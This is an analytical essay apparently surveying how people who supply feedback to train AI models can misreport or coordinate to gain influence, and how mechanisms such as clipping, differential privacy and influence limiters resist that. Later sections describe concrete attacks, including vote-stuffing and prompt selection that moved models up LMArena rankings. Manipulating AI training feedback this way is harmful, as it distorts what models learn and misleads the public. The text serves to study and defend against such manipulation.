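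Given the assumption, the paper proves two bounds. With n comparisons from each of k labelers and d features, a labeler's gain from lying is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

C × κ × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

where C is a constant and κ measures how poorly the labeler's comparisons cover the ways the model might end up behaving. Four times as many comparisons halve the possible gain. The comparisons have to cover all possible behaviour, and not only good behaviour, because a lie might push the model anywhere.

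The constant includes a factor that grows exponentially with how strong preferences can be. If the value of an answer can be as high as 5 on the Bradley–Terry scale, the factor is about 150, and offsetting it would take 150², or 22,500, times as many comparisons. This is only an upper limit, so the real gain may be much smaller.

The second bound limits how far the chosen policy can fall short of the best one. Without constants and logarithms, it is √(d/k) + k × √(d/n), with the second term multiplied by a measure of how poorly the data cover the best policy. More labelers shrink the first term but increase the second. A developer who doubles the number of labelers needs four times as many comparisons from each, or eight times as many in total, to keep the second term constant.

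The first term also has a problem. The proof in the 2025 version assumes that the labelers' median approaches their average as their number grows. That is true when opinion is spread symmetrically around the average, but not in general. Suppose 60% of labelers give a feature a weight of 1 and 40% give it a weight of −2. The average is −0.2, so the best policy minimises the feature. The median is 1, so the method maximises it, and adding more labelers with the same mix of views doesn't correct this. It isn't unusual for a minority to care twice as much as the majority. The first bound doesn't depend on this step, so the protection against lying still holds.

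The 2025 version reports no experiments. The method shows that near-truthfulness is possible in principle for features a developer can set separately, but its bounds are not a forecast for a commercial chatbot.

### Overstating the strength of a preference

Wojtowicz and colleagues identify a simpler way to gain influence under ordinary RLHF. In the Bradley–Terry model, a labeler with a mild preference, a one-point difference in score, chooses the answer they prefer only about 73% of the time. A labeler who chooses it every time appears to have a much stronger preference.

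To see why exaggerating helps a labeler, suppose that the questions in training resemble those in use and that every labeler is equally likely to label any question. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that the trained model then gives each person the same expected benefit as a lottery that draws a labeler at random for each question and copies their choice. A labeler who chooses A every time therefore adds more to the chance of A than one who chooses it 73% of the time. However strong a preference labelers report, they would benefit more from reporting a stronger one.

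A single labeler out of a hundred adds only about a quarter of a percentage point this way, but the effects of many labelers add up. Suppose 60 labelers mildly prefer A and 40 mildly prefer B. If all of them answer as the model expects, the chatbot gives A about 55% of the time. If the 60 instead always choose A, this rises to 71%.

Probably no one would call this lying, since a labeler who always clicks on the answer they like better is doing what the instructions ask. The "honest" behaviour in the model involves random hesitation that people can't be expected to produce on purpose. Checking individual answers would find nothing wrong, but the developer loses information about how much each labeler cares.

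If every labeler already chooses their preferred answer every time, they cannot exaggerate how strongly they prefer it, and Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that RLHF is then strategyproof. But the proof assumes that the chatbot reproduces the labelers' choice frequencies. The last step of RLHF can instead magnify small leads, which the proof does not cover.

### Voting on each question

Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest ignoring how strongly contributors prefer one answer to another. In *voting by issues*, the developer considers each pair of possible answers separately and counts only which one each contributor prefers. The developer can combine the votes using almost any rule, as long as extra support never makes an answer less likely and a unanimous choice always wins. Each contributor's total benefit is the sum of their benefits on each question. An honest vote on a question can only help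 them there, and lying gains them nothing on other questions, so the rule is strategyproof.

Random dictatorship belongs to this family. If 60% of contributors prefer A, the assistant gives A 60% of the time. A single model can reproduce the same expected benefits exactly or as closely as desired, so the developer doesn't need a separate model for each contributor.

This doesn't contradict Gibbard's theorem, which leaves random dictatorship as the only option, because Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that everyone's preferences are weighted sums of the same fixed features. That assumption rules out enough possible preferences to allow other rules. If people care about something the features leave out, the guarantee covers only the part of their preferences that the features capture.

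Ignoring how strongly people hold their preferences can lead to much worse outcomes. Suppose 90 people prefer A by one unit each and 10 prefer B by 20 units each. B is better in total, by 200 to 90, but random dictatorship picks A nine times out of ten, which is worse than tossing a coin. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that random dictatorship can do arbitrarily badly compared with the best policy.

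They also measured the loss on four existing sets of human choices. They fitted feature weights to each person's choices and calculated how much each policy would improve on picking between two options at random. The loss is the part of the best possible improvement that an equal-chance random dictatorship fails to achieve. The majority margin is the average gap between the shares preferring each option, so a margin of 0.60 means a split of 80 to 20.

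| Choices between | Loss | Average majority margin |
|---|---|---|
| Patients waiting for a kidney | 15.7% | 0.66 |
| Chatbot answers (Community Alignment) | 26.0% | 0.60 |
| Recipients of donated food | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Victims of an unavoidable accident (Moral Machine) | 41.8% | 0.41 |

The loss grows as people disagree more, but none of the datasets comes near the worst case. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed about which features were good but differed over how much they mattered. The chatbot data, which come from 2,387 annotators, are the most relevant here. The food data come from only 19 people.

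A loss of 26% is substantial, but it may overstate how much benefit is lost by removing the incentive to misreport. The loss is measured against a policy that maximises total benefit using everyone's fitted preferences. If people had a reason to exaggerate, the developer wouldn't have those preferences to work with, and nobody has measured how well the policy would do with distorted ones.

The comparison also leaves out majority voting on each question, which is strategyproof under the same assumptions. If everyone's preferences on a question were equally strong, majority voting would lose nothing, while random dictatorship would lose 40% on an 80–20 split. But under majority voting, one person can flip the answer when the vote is close, whereas under random dictatorship with 100 contributors, no one can change the answer's probability by more than one percentage point. So a developer who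 wants both truthfulness and low influence has a reason to accept the losses from random dictatorship.

Random answers also have a practical drawback. If 10% of contributors would let the assistant answer a dangerous request, a user who tries ten times has about a 65% chance of getting an answer, assuming each try is a new random draw.

### The "alignment trilemma"

The definitions Sahoo and colleagues use don't support their claim that no RLHF system can be representative, computationally feasible and robust all at once, though the claim resembles a broader version of these theorems.

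The paper calls a policy representative if the developer's estimate of its average value is accurate, however low that value is. Even a chatbot that everyone hates is representative if the developer knows how much they hate it. A policy is robust if its average value stays above some minimum, which the paper does not specify, under nearly all disturbances, such as corrupted labels or hostile prompts.

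Corrupted labels and hostile prompts cannot change a chatbot that ignores all feedback and gives every user the same polite reply. An ordinary poll would estimate its average value closely enough, and the computing is trivial. If the minimum is no higher than the value people put on the polite reply, this chatbot satisfies all three conditions. If the minimum is higher, the chatbot might fail, but so might every other policy, for reasons unrelated to computing time.

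This chatbot is useless, but these definitions allow it, and an impossibility theorem has to rule it out. To do that, they would need another condition, something like responsiveness. The definitions also don't include a contributor who weighs whether to lie, so the trilemma has no bearing on the incentive to misreport.

The paper's estimates of the work required have a similar weakness. The paper puts the number of samples needed for global representation at 10 to 100 million, and it calculates the work needed for full robustness by multiplying the size of the population by the number of possible disturbances. But a random sample is enough to estimate an average, so there is no need to check every person against every disturbance, which would be hopeless. The figure therefore applies to one particularly laborious method and is not a limit on all methods. There may well be a real tension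 between broad participation and security, but the stronger evidence for it comes from the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem and from experiments with corrupted feedback.

### Large numbers of contributors

The obvious objection is that the theorems use a standard that rules out any gain from misreporting, however small or unlikely. With a million contributors, one person who writes 100 instead of 70 moves the average by 0.00003 points. In an evenly split vote, the chance of being decisive falls from 8% with 100 voters to about 0.08% with a million. Few people would bother to work out how to misreport for so little influence.

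The economists Eduardo Azevedo and Eric Budish made this idea precise in *Strategy-proofness in the Large* (2019). A rule passes their test if the gain from misreporting shrinks to zero as the number of participants grows. The test assumes that the others' reports are drawn independently from a distribution in which every report is possible, and that the participant knows this distribution but not the actual reports. Many rules that fail the strict test pass this one, and Azevedo and Budish argue that designers usually lose little by requiring rules to pass it.

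The test is informative in markets. If auction winners pay their own bids, a bidder gains by bidding low even among thousands of others, because the lie changes their own price. A single bidder among thousands has much less reason to lie if all winners pay the same price, because one bid can hardly affect it.

A pooled input process has no private payment of this kind. Everyone gets the same AI, so a contributor can gain only by changing it for everyone, and that gain shrinks as their influence does. Averaging therefore passes the test easily, but so do many other rules, so the test doesn't help much in choosing between them.

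Passing it also doesn't guarantee an honest result. In the earlier example, where 60% of contributors wanted 55 and 40% wanted 30, exaggeration moved the average from 45 to 55. With a million contributors in the same proportions, each person's lie would have one ten-thousandth of the effect, but if everyone exaggerated, the average would still move by ten points. The developer is relying on most people not bothering to exaggerate for so small a gain. That is plausible when lying takes effort, but less so for ratings, where the top of the scale is as easy to click as any other point and people may exaggerate out of habit or to express how they feel.

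The assumption that reports are independent also matters, because it rules out people misreporting together. Even when there are many raters overall, one person can noticeably shift the average on a topic that few of them rate. If a company averages only ten ratings on a local dispute, one rater who writes 100 instead of 70 raises the average by three points.

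## Caps on what one contributor can change

When few people rate a topic, a developer can reduce one person's power over it by capping how much each contributor can change. A *fixed cap* is the same for everyone and doesn't change over time. An *earned cap* starts very low and rises as a contributor builds a record of useful input.

### Clipping and the regularised median

The simplest fixed cap is to clip extreme answers. In the refusal example with 100 contributors, suppose the developer treats anything below 25 as 25 and anything above 75 as 75 before taking the average. One contributor can then change the average by at most half a point, down from one point. Clipping matters more when the scale has no upper limit, and it would have stopped the labeler in the previous section who claimed a preference 99 times as strong as anyone else's.

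Clipping answers to a fixed range limits one person's influence much less when few people answer. If only one person rates a question, the clipped average is that person's clipped answer. The median has the same weakness. *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) presents rules for this situation, where there are far more items than any voter can rate. Tournesol, a platform on which volunteers compare YouTube videos, uses their work.

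They require that removing any one voter's input should change each score by less than some limit L, whatever the other voters have said and however few of them there are. F dishonest voters can then move a score by at most F × L. (A voter who switches from one extreme to the other can move it by up to 2L, because switching amounts to removing one answer and adding another.) The plain average and the plain median both fail this test. One rule that passes is the *quadratically regularised median*, which picks the outcome z that minimises

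z²/(2L) + |z − θ₁| + |z − θ₂| + … + |z − θₙ|

Here θ₁ to θₙ are the contributors' answers, and all positions are distances from a default setting. Without the first term, the formula gives the ordinary median. The first term is a penalty for moving away from the default. Unless the outcome lands exactly on somebody's answer, the minimum is where

z = L × (number of answers above z − number of answers below z)

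so each contributor pushes the outcome by L towards their own side, no matter how extreme their answer is.

With a default of 50 and L = 0.5, the setting moves to 60 if 60 contributors write 80 and 40 write 20. If all 100 write 100, it moves all the way to 100, so the public keeps its full power. But if only one person answers a question and writes 100, the setting moves only to 50.5, and ten people acting together can move it only to 55. With the average or the median, that one person could have set it to 100. The rule works much like the evenly spaced fixed answers in the previous section, and people with single-peaked preferences again gain nothing by exaggerating.

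Allouah and colleagues also offer a capped average, which clips answers to a band around the regularised median. The band widens as more people answer. On the same scale with L = 0.5, it extends 1.25 points either side of that median for ten contributors and 12.5 points for a hundred. With 800 or more contributors, their theorem guarantees that the result equals the ordinary average.

Allouah and colleagues' full method first puts everyone's scores on a common scale, because some people rate everything harshly and others generously. Given enough voters whose ratings overlap, it recovers any preferences that all of them share. They conjecture that no rule that caps each person's influence can always recover preferences shared by only a majority of the active voters. If they are right, a capped process in which each person rates only a few items will sometimes miss what most people want.

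### Adding noise

A developer can also add random noise to hide each person's effect. The standard method is *differential privacy*, which computer scientists developed to protect people whose data are used in a calculation. A procedure is ε-differentially private if changing one person's input can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, which is roughly 1 + ε when ε is small. With ε = 0.01, one person could raise a 20% chance to at most about 20.2%.

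McSherry and Talwar, in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (2007), observed that this also limits what anyone can gain by lying. Roth (2014), in *Intro to Differential Privacy for Game Theorists, and Digital Goods Auctions*, gives a short proof. Score every possible result from 0, the worst for a given contributor, to 1, the best. If lying can multiply the probability of each result by at most e^ε, it can multiply the contributor's expected benefit by at most e^ε too. Therefore:

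benefit from honesty ≥ e^−ε × benefit from lying ≥ (1 − ε) × benefit from lying ≥ benefit from lying − ε

The last step holds because the benefit from lying cannot exceed 1. With ε = 0.01, a liar gains at most 1% of the maximum possible benefit. The proof assumes nothing else about what people want, so it covers preferences that are not single-peaked and outcomes that do not lie on a line. The result doesn't contradict the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, because that theorem concerns rules under which no one can ever gain by lying.

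The amount of noise needed depends on the number of contributors. For an average, the usual method is to add noise whose typical size is one person's largest possible effect divided by ε. With 100 contributors, one person can move the average by at most 1 point, so at ε = 0.01 the typical noise is 1/0.01, or 100 points. That is the whole scale, so the result is useless. At the same ε, the typical noise is one point with 10,000 contributors and a hundredth of a point with a million.

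If the developer is choosing between separate options, the *exponential mechanism* does a similar job. It picks an option at random, with a probability that rises exponentially with the option's score. Suppose each option's score is its number of votes, there are four options and ε is again 0.01. The bound in Roth's notes implies that the chosen option will be within about 880 votes of the most popular one at least 95% of the time. That margin is too wide to be useful in a consultation of 1,000 people, but it hardly matters in one of a million.

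The protection weakens quickly when people act together. If k people change their input, they can multiply the probability of a result by up to e^(kε), and the same proof then limits their gain to 1 − e^(−kε). For ε = 0.01, this gives:

| People acting together | Largest factor on any result's probability | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 1% |
| 10 | 1.11 | 10% |
| 100 | 2.7 | 63% |
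| 500 | 148 | 99% |

McSherry and Talwar describe these mechanisms in their abstract as "automatically resilient to coalitions". That seems fair for ten people, but the limit for a hundred is 63% of the maximum possible benefit, which barely constrains them.

The 63% is a worst case, and a group's gain depends on what it wants. Among 10,000 contributors, 100 people can move the average by one point. If their benefit rises steadily along the scale, they gain about 1%, with or without noise. They can gain much more if they care only whether the assistant ends up above some threshold. If honest input would put the average half a point below that threshold, and noise is typically one point, lying could raise their chance of success from about 30% to about 70%.

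Smaller values of ε would protect against larger groups but require more noise. Hiding a group's effect takes noise about as large as the change the group can make. For an average, that change is the group's share of the contributors times the length of the scale. On a 100-point scale, hiding the effect of a tenth of the contributors would therefore take about ten points of noise, whether there are a thousand contributors or a million.

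Roth also objects that if no report makes much difference to anyone's benefit, honesty is nearly the best choice, but so is every other answer, so contributors have no reason to be honest. He suggests having the noisy procedure choose something general, such as a price, and then letting each person's own report decide what that person gets at that price. The mechanism in *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (2010) goes further and occasionally switches to a second rule that punishes lying. It is strategyproof when people's values are private, and it falls short of the optimum by an amount on the order of one over the square root of the number of people.

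The 2010 paper applies its method to pricing and to locating facilities, where each person buys or uses something individually, so lying can leave that person worse off. A shared assistant usually has no such consequence for individual contributors, so they have little reason either to lie or to answer carefully.

### The Influence Limiter

A fixed cap is the same for a contributor who has been helpful a thousand times and an account opened this morning, while an earned cap depends on how helpful the contributor has been. *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) describes an earned cap for recommender systems, which use past ratings to predict what someone will like. Vendors have an interest in corrupting these systems, and Resnick and Sami mention a side market in which people could pay to have articles rated highly on the news site Digg.

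Their algorithm, the *Influence Limiter*, makes recommendations to a target, who may be one user or a group that receives identical recommendations. It works roughly as follows:

1. The system predicts how much the target will like an item, using the ratings so far.
2. A new rater rates the item, and the system works out how far this would normally move the prediction.
3. It moves the prediction only so far that, if the rater turns out to be wrong, the extra error will not exceed the rater's current allowance.
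4. The target tries the item and rates it. The system compares the error of the prediction just before the new rating with the error just after, and credits or debits the rater with the difference.
5. The rater's next allowance is the net total of all these credits and debits, plus a small constant c/n.

A new rater has no record, so it can do at most c/n of damage at first. After that, the damage it can do is never more than the good it has already done plus c/n. Each identity's net damage over its whole history is therefore at most c/n, and an attacker with n identities can do at most c in total. If c = 1 and one unit of damage is one completely wrong prediction, all n identities together can do no more net damage than one such prediction. This limit doesn't depend on the number of honest raters.

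Someone who wants as much influence as possible over the predictions does best by rating honestly, because accurate ratings increase the influence they are allowed. Differential privacy doesn't give people this reason to rate honestly.

The developer has to choose n in advance, and a larger n means a smaller starting allowance. Until the system trusts a genuine rater, it discards some of the information they provide. Resnick and Sami prove that this loss is at most on the order of log(n/c) for each genuine rater.

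A simplified example shows where the logarithm comes from. Suppose c = 1, and each of a new rater's ratings removes as much error as it could have added. The rater's allowance then doubles with each rating. If the developer has prepared for 100 false identities, the allowance starts at 0.01 and passes 1 after seven ratings. If the developer has prepared for 10,000, it starts at 0.0001 and passes 1 after fourteen. The defence covers a hundred times as many identities, while log(n/c) doubles from 4.6 to 9.2 in natural logarithms.

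Resnick and Sami also prove that any method with the same guarantee must, in the worst case, discard information on the order of log(n/c) from each genuine rater. The proof relies on attackers who guess at random. If each guess has an even chance of being right, one or two of 100 guessers will probably be right six times in a row, and about one of 10,000 will be right thirteen times in a row. The system can't safely trust a genuine rater until they have a longer record than luck could produce. If attackers can create unlimited false identities, a robust system has to ignore everyone.

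Fourteen ratings is not much to ask of someone who rates films for years, but it would be a lot in most of the consultations that developers have run. In OpenAI's 2025 exercise, each participant looked at 5 to 20 prompts, so many would have finished before their answers counted for much.

The guarantee also limits only *net* damage, so a rater who has done a lot of good can then do a similar amount of harm. That may be acceptable in a film recommender, because the users come out about even. But someone who wants to change what an assistant tells people about an election could build up influence on thousands of harmless cooking questions and then use all of it on the election. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) traces the underlying idea to economic work on repeated games, in which a player can benefit from building a reputation for being a type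 of person they are not.

Keeping a separate record for each topic would prevent this, but every contributor would have to start again on each topic, and no one would ever build enough of a record on topics with few questions.

Resnick and Sami also point out that the system counts only the immediate change in the prediction against a rater, even though an early rating can distort how the system interprets later ones. An attacker who knows the formula can work out these later effects in advance.

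### When nobody can check who was right

Every step of the Influence Limiter depends on the target eventually rating the item. A film recommender gets that check without extra work, because people watch the film. There may be no comparable check on how readily an assistant should refuse a borderline request. Two contributors may still disagree about that after seeing every consequence, without either having made a factual mistake.

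The target can be a group, so a developer could get round this by treating the public as the target. The developer could ask a representative sample of people to use the assistant for a while and then rate its behaviour. Contributors would earn influence by moving the setting towards what the sample later approves of. These ratings may be a reasonable standard to check contributions against, because people often judge an assistant's behaviour better after using it for some time.

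The problem is that contributors would now be forecasting other people's views. Suppose the current prediction is 50 and the sample's later ratings favour a setting of 45. A contributor who sincerely wants 70, and writes 70, moves the prediction away from 45 and loses allowance. The same person could gain allowance by writing 45. That would be a misreport in the sense used here, although a harmless one if the developer only wants a forecast of public opinion. Anyone who keeps honestly reporting an unusual view ends up with almost no influence.

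Earned caps are worth having only when the developer's trustworthy sample can't judge everything, since otherwise the developer could ask the sample and ignore everyone else. For example, the sample might rate one question in fifty, chosen after the contributors have answered. Contributors would then have to be useful on nearly all the questions to keep their allowances, because they wouldn't know which ones would be rated. The rated questions would still have to resemble the rest, and Resnick and Sami list both selection bias and how to safely combine several targets' ratings as problems for future work.

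### Christiano's protocol

A check can differ from person to person. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2016) considers a community whose members repeatedly decide whether to interact with each other, or with items such as films and restaurants. The only check is users' reports of how well each interaction went for them, so the protocol doesn't need a general measure of which films are good.

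The protocol keeps a probability that each pair will interact when they have the chance. Each probability starts at 1, and a learning algorithm adjusts them slightly after each report. Christiano proves that any group whose members follow the protocol will do nearly as well in total as if they had known each other from the start and dealt only with each other. For films or restaurants, the comparison is with a group that already knew the best ones. If a group were doing much worse than this, raising the probabilities within it and lowering those between its members and outsiders would noticeably improve its results. The algorithm's adjustments are always close to the best available, so it would already have made that change.

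The guarantee holds for every such group at once, even if the groups have incompatible tastes and even if manipulators are a large majority. It is the strongest answer to the objection that values have no correct answers to check against, because two groups can each get what suits them without either having to be right.

With such a cap, a strong guarantee takes many rounds. If k is the number of rounds per user and α is the share of users who are honest, the guarantee limits each honest user's loss to about k^(2/3)/α, leaving out constants and taking payoffs between −1 and 1. With half the users honest and k = 1,000, the limit is 200, or 0.2 per round. Halving the limit per round takes eight times as many rounds per user.

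Christiano calls the protocol "far from practical". He estimates that, in one of the paper's settings, tighter bounds might reduce the number of interactions each user needs from tens of thousands to hundreds. The protocol assumes that the system can verify identities, and its bounds are too loose to discourage an attacker who can create many false identities. It also doesn't give honest people an incentive to stay honest, because each user could benefit by understating how well an interaction went.

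For an AI's values, the larger problem is that the protocol keeps incompatible groups happy by giving them different things. One group can watch horror films while another watches musicals. If 60 people want a refusal setting of 55 and 40 want 30, an assistant can satisfy everyone only if its setting can differ between users. Christiano's guarantee therefore applies at best to the behaviour that a developer is willing to let users choose. It doesn't cover rules that everybody shares, such as which requests the assistant refuses no matter who is asking.

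### Weighting labelers by their accuracy

Where the truth does come out later, a developer can reward accuracy directly. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, extend a method from their own conference paper of 2025. Workers report a probability that one answer is better than another, and the developer trains the model on the weighted average of their reports. Everyone starts with a weight of 1. After each round, the developer finds out which answers were correct and multiplies each worker's weight by

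1 − α × (the worker's average squared error)

where α is a small constant (unrelated to Christiano's α).

Squared error penalises exaggeration. A worker who thinks an answer has a 60% chance of being correct expects a squared error of 0.24 from reporting 0.6, 0.28 from reporting 0.8, and 0.40 from reporting certainty. Hao and Duan prove that honest reports maximise a worker's expected weight, and that the developer's average loss approaches that of the best worker as the number of rounds grows. In a simulation with five workers, the most accurate one's share of the total weight rose from 20% to over 90% within 500 rounds.

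Hao and Duan's method addresses dishonesty by workers who want weight, or the payment that comes with it, and don't care what the model ends up doing. Dishonesty by someone who does care matters more here. That person could report honestly for 499 rounds, acquire 90% of the weight and then lie in the last round, moving the result by up to 90% of the scale. The Influence Limiter would have limited that person's net damage to c/n. Reweighting has no comparable limit, and it also lets a would-be briber see exactly whom to approach.

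The method also depends on facts that can be checked afterwards. Hao and Duan's examples are whether a road is congested, which road sensors can show, and whether a radio channel is in use, which transmission records can show. They note that ordinary crowdsourcing tasks lack this kind of verification.

The method provably tolerates some mistakes in the check. If each verified answer is wrong with probability at most ε (here an error rate, not a privacy parameter), a worker's best lie differs from the truth by at most ε. This requires the errors to be independent of the workers' reports, but contributors to a value question may well be able to influence whatever the developer uses as a check.

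Some systems have no outside check on workers' reports, so they estimate the right answer from the reports themselves and give more weight to workers whose reports are close to that estimate. Hao and Duan prove that a common version of this method can give workers a reason to misreport, because they can look reliable by siding with the majority. On questions of value, such a system would reward conformity.

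### Newcomers and small groups

Under every earned cap, newcomers start with less influence than established contributors, and they can take a long time to catch up. Hao and Duan describe their method as adapting quickly to a more accurate newcomer, and give a formula for the longest this should take on average. With five workers and 500 rounds, as in their simulation, the formula gives about 430 rounds for a newcomer who has a tenth of an established worker's weight and an average squared error that is 0.1 lower. If each round is a weekly update, an example Hao and Duan mention, the newcomer might wait more than eight years.

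An earned cap, which rises as a contributor builds up a record, gives newcomers the least influence. This matters most when public opinion changes because different people start taking part. If younger users have different views from those who joined earlier, the cap limits the people whose views the developer has not yet heard. A patient attacker can get around it by opening accounts years ahead and letting them build up a record.

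Both kinds of cap disadvantage small groups with strong and legitimate concerns. Suppose 95 of 100 contributors are content with a setting of 50 for some kind of medical question. The other five have a rare illness that makes the usual advice dangerous, so they write 100. A plain average gives 52.5, which at least shows that something is wrong. The capped average of Allouah and colleagues, with L = 0.5, gives 50.6, and their regularised median gives exactly 50. An earned cap based on the whole public's later ratings would be worse still, because the five patients would lose some influence each time they gave their honest view.

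A developer could make patients with that illness the target group for questions about it, so that the patients' later ratings decide whose input was useful. But somebody would have to decide who counts as a patient, and an attacker who could pass as one would face a much smaller group. The developer could instead let the five explain their reasons and then ask the other 95 again. If the reasons are good, many of the 95 may change their answers, which a cap would not prevent.

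## Groups, false identities and persuaded contributors

A cap on each contributor's influence limits what one person can do alone, but not how many contributors push in the same direction. An actor can increase that number while keeping each contributor within the cap by coordinating real contributors, inventing false ones, or persuading or paying people to change their answers.

### A hundred votes in ten thousand

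Suppose 10,000 people vote on whether an assistant should be lenient or strict, and the majority wins. If 9,900 of them choose by coin flip, the gap between the two sides will typically be about 100 votes. If the other 100 all vote strict, they can cancel a gap of that size, and the chance of a strict result rises from 50% to about 84%.

Ten people voting together would raise their side's chance of winning to 54%, and 200 would raise it to 98%. The typical gap between the two sides grows only with the square root of the number of voters, so 1,000 people in a vote of a million would have the same effect as 100 in a vote of 10,000, although they would make up only 0.1% of the voters. If the answers are averaged instead, 100 people in 10,000 cannot move the result by more than 1% of the scale.

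### How small a controlling group can be

In *Collective Coin Flipping, Robust Voting Schemes and Minima of Banzhaf Values*, Ben-Or and Linial (1985) found that some yes/no voting rules resist groups much better than majority voting does. They define a group's influence as the chance that the result is still undecided after everyone else has voted at random.

One of their rules, known as "tribes", divides the voters into small teams and chooses strict if at least one team votes for it unanimously. With 1,000 teams of ten, each voter has about a 0.07% chance of being decisive, compared with 0.8% under majority voting. Cherniavsky and Rudra (2005) explain in *More on the influence of variables on boolean functions* that no balanced rule can limit individual influence better than this by more than a constant factor. But any ten people on the same team can force a strict result, so a rule that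 protects very well against individuals can still protect very badly against groups.

Two theorems limit what any rule can achieve against groups. Ben-Or and Linial proved that for every group size k, some group of that size has influence of at least a constant times k/n. The step-by-step argument similarly gave groups at least their share. In *The Influence of Variables on Boolean Functions*, Kahn, Kalai and Linial proved a stronger limit for rules under which both outcomes are equally likely. As the number of voters grows, a group making up a shrinking share of them can almost always keep the outcome open until it votes. The group needs on the order of n/log n members. If the constant were 1, that would be 11% of 10,000 voters and 7% of a million. The constant is not known to be 1, so these figures only show how slowly the share falls.

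Majority voting is far from this limit, since a group of 300 among 10,000 voters gets its way about 99.9% of the time. According to *The influence of large coalitions*, there is a better rule that limits the influence of every group, up to a certain size, to roughly its share of the voters.

The theorem of Kahn and colleagues covers only rules that turn a single round of votes into a yes or a no without added randomness. A developer can avoid it by averaging or by using random dictatorship, which lets 100 people in 10,000 change the probability of an answer by only one percentage point. *Coin-flipping games immune against linear-sized coalitions* (Alon and Naor, 2002) shows that several rounds of play can also keep a group's influence within a constant multiple of its share. However, honest players in these games move at random to produce a random result, so the games don't help a developer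 find out what people think.

### When real opinions move together

All these figures assume that the other voters decide independently. Hatami and Zuckerman extended the theorem of Kahn and colleagues to voters who lean one way but still vote independently, and later work covers some kinds of weak correlation. People's opinions can be strongly correlated, because they read the same news and belong to the same parties.

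A small group usually has less power when other people's votes are correlated, because close results are rarer. If every level of support from 0% to 100% is equally likely, the 100 people voting together raise their side's chance of winning from 50% to only about 50.5%. Even a slight lean among the other 9,900 voters usually defeats the group. If each of them votes strict with probability 52%, 100 people voting lenient win about once in 700 votes.

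Larger groups can still gain by misreporting their preferences. Slinko's *How the Size of a Coalition Affects Its Chances* considers very large elections with three options, using a standard model in which votes are correlated. With no limit on group size, some group of voters could gain by misreporting in 29% of cases under plurality voting (where the option with the most first choices wins) and in about half under the Borda count. Standard reward models rank answers by their Borda scores, so RLHF uses one of the more vulnerable rules.

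Correlation between honest people's opinions also makes groups harder to detect. If honest people answered independently, a hundred accounts giving the same answers to fifty questions would obviously be fraudulent. But when honest people's opinions come in clusters, those accounts might belong to members of the same church.

### Holding a group to its share

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes *population-proportional alignment*, a training method that limits a group's gain relative to its size. For each possible answer, the method measures the share of people who prefer it to the rival answer it does worst against. The assistant then gives each answer with a probability proportional to that share.

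With only two answers, a 51–49 split produces one answer 51% of the time and the other 49%. RLHF pushed to its limit would instead give the more popular answer every time, so its behaviour could reverse completely if a few votes shifted near 50%.

Kim and colleagues define a group as everyone who shares the same favourite answer. If the group's share of the population is w, they prove that misreporting by its members can't raise the probability of their favourite above

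u/(u + 1 − w) ≤ (1 + w)/2

The simpler limit on the right is very loose for small groups, since it would let 1% of the population reach 50.5%. The limit on the left is more useful. If 30% of people prefer a group's favourite to either of two rivals, and the group is 10% of the population, this limit is 25%. If the two rivals are evenly matched, honest reports already give the favourite 23%, so lying can add at most two percentage points. The favourite gets more than the group's 10% because other people like it as a second choice.

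In an experiment with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, a group that misreported raised its favourite's probability by an average of 6.1 percentage points under RLHF. The gain was 1.2 points under a method based on game theory and about 0.09 points under a version of the proportional method. The tradeoff for this protection is that the chosen films are less popular. The fully proportional version's choices beat a randomly drawn film 60% of the time, compared with 78% for RLHF.

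The guarantee does not remove an individual's incentive to misreport, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. It also takes the number of people in each group as given, so if an actor adds 200 false identities to a group, the group counts as 200 people larger.

### Experiments on model leaderboards

Some of the most detailed evidence on coordinated input comes from public leaderboards that rank language models. Visitors see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site usually combines the votes with the Bradley–Terry model, which RLHF also uses.

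In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) used a public dataset of over 100,000 votes on 55 models from the LMArena leaderboard. They added as many as 10,000 strategic votes, about 10% of the total, and recalculated the ranking. The added votes moved some models up by as many as 20 places, and 23 of the 55 rose more than ten. Moving a model up two or three places often took fewer than 2,000 added votes.

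Many of the votes were between models other than the one being promoted. The ranking depends on how strong each model's rivals look, so an attacker promoting model A can help it by voting for a weak model over one of A's close competitors. Voting for A whenever it appeared, and otherwise for the worse of the two models, worked nearly as well as a full calculation.

In a second attack, the attacker asks questions that suit the model they want to promote and then votes sincerely. The researchers moved one model from 33rd place to 18th by adding comparisons in Hungarian, and as few as 500 well-chosen questions could shift some rankings. A pooled input process that lets contributors write their own prompts has the same weakness, and checking whether people report their real views would not reveal it. The best defence is probably to give each type of question a fixed weight, however many people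 ask it.

Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of dishonest votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. LMArena's main text leaderboard has more than five million votes, so 2% would be about 100,000. The researchers ran simulations on past data, and their main results assume the attacker can tell which models wrote the answers. They could identify open models with over 80% precision, but did much worse with commercial ones.

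Far fewer votes can matter when the leaders are nearly tied. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, found that reversing three votes out of 57,477, or deleting five, was enough to change the top-ranked model. Adding nine votes, the only one of these changes an outsider could make, was also enough. The researchers used full knowledge of the data to choose the most influential votes, and randomly chosen changes did almost nothing to the overall ranking. Making the new order statistically clear, rather than just reversing two close scores, took about 13 times as many changes on average.

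### The "Not Interested" button

In *With a Little Help From My Friends* (2026), De Toni, Consonni and colleagues studied coordinated feedback on a video platform. In the design they tested, users can mark a video "Not Interested". The platform applies a single filter to everyone, strict enough to keep the expected rate of these complaints below a target. When the filter removes a video, the platform often replaces it with one the user has already seen.

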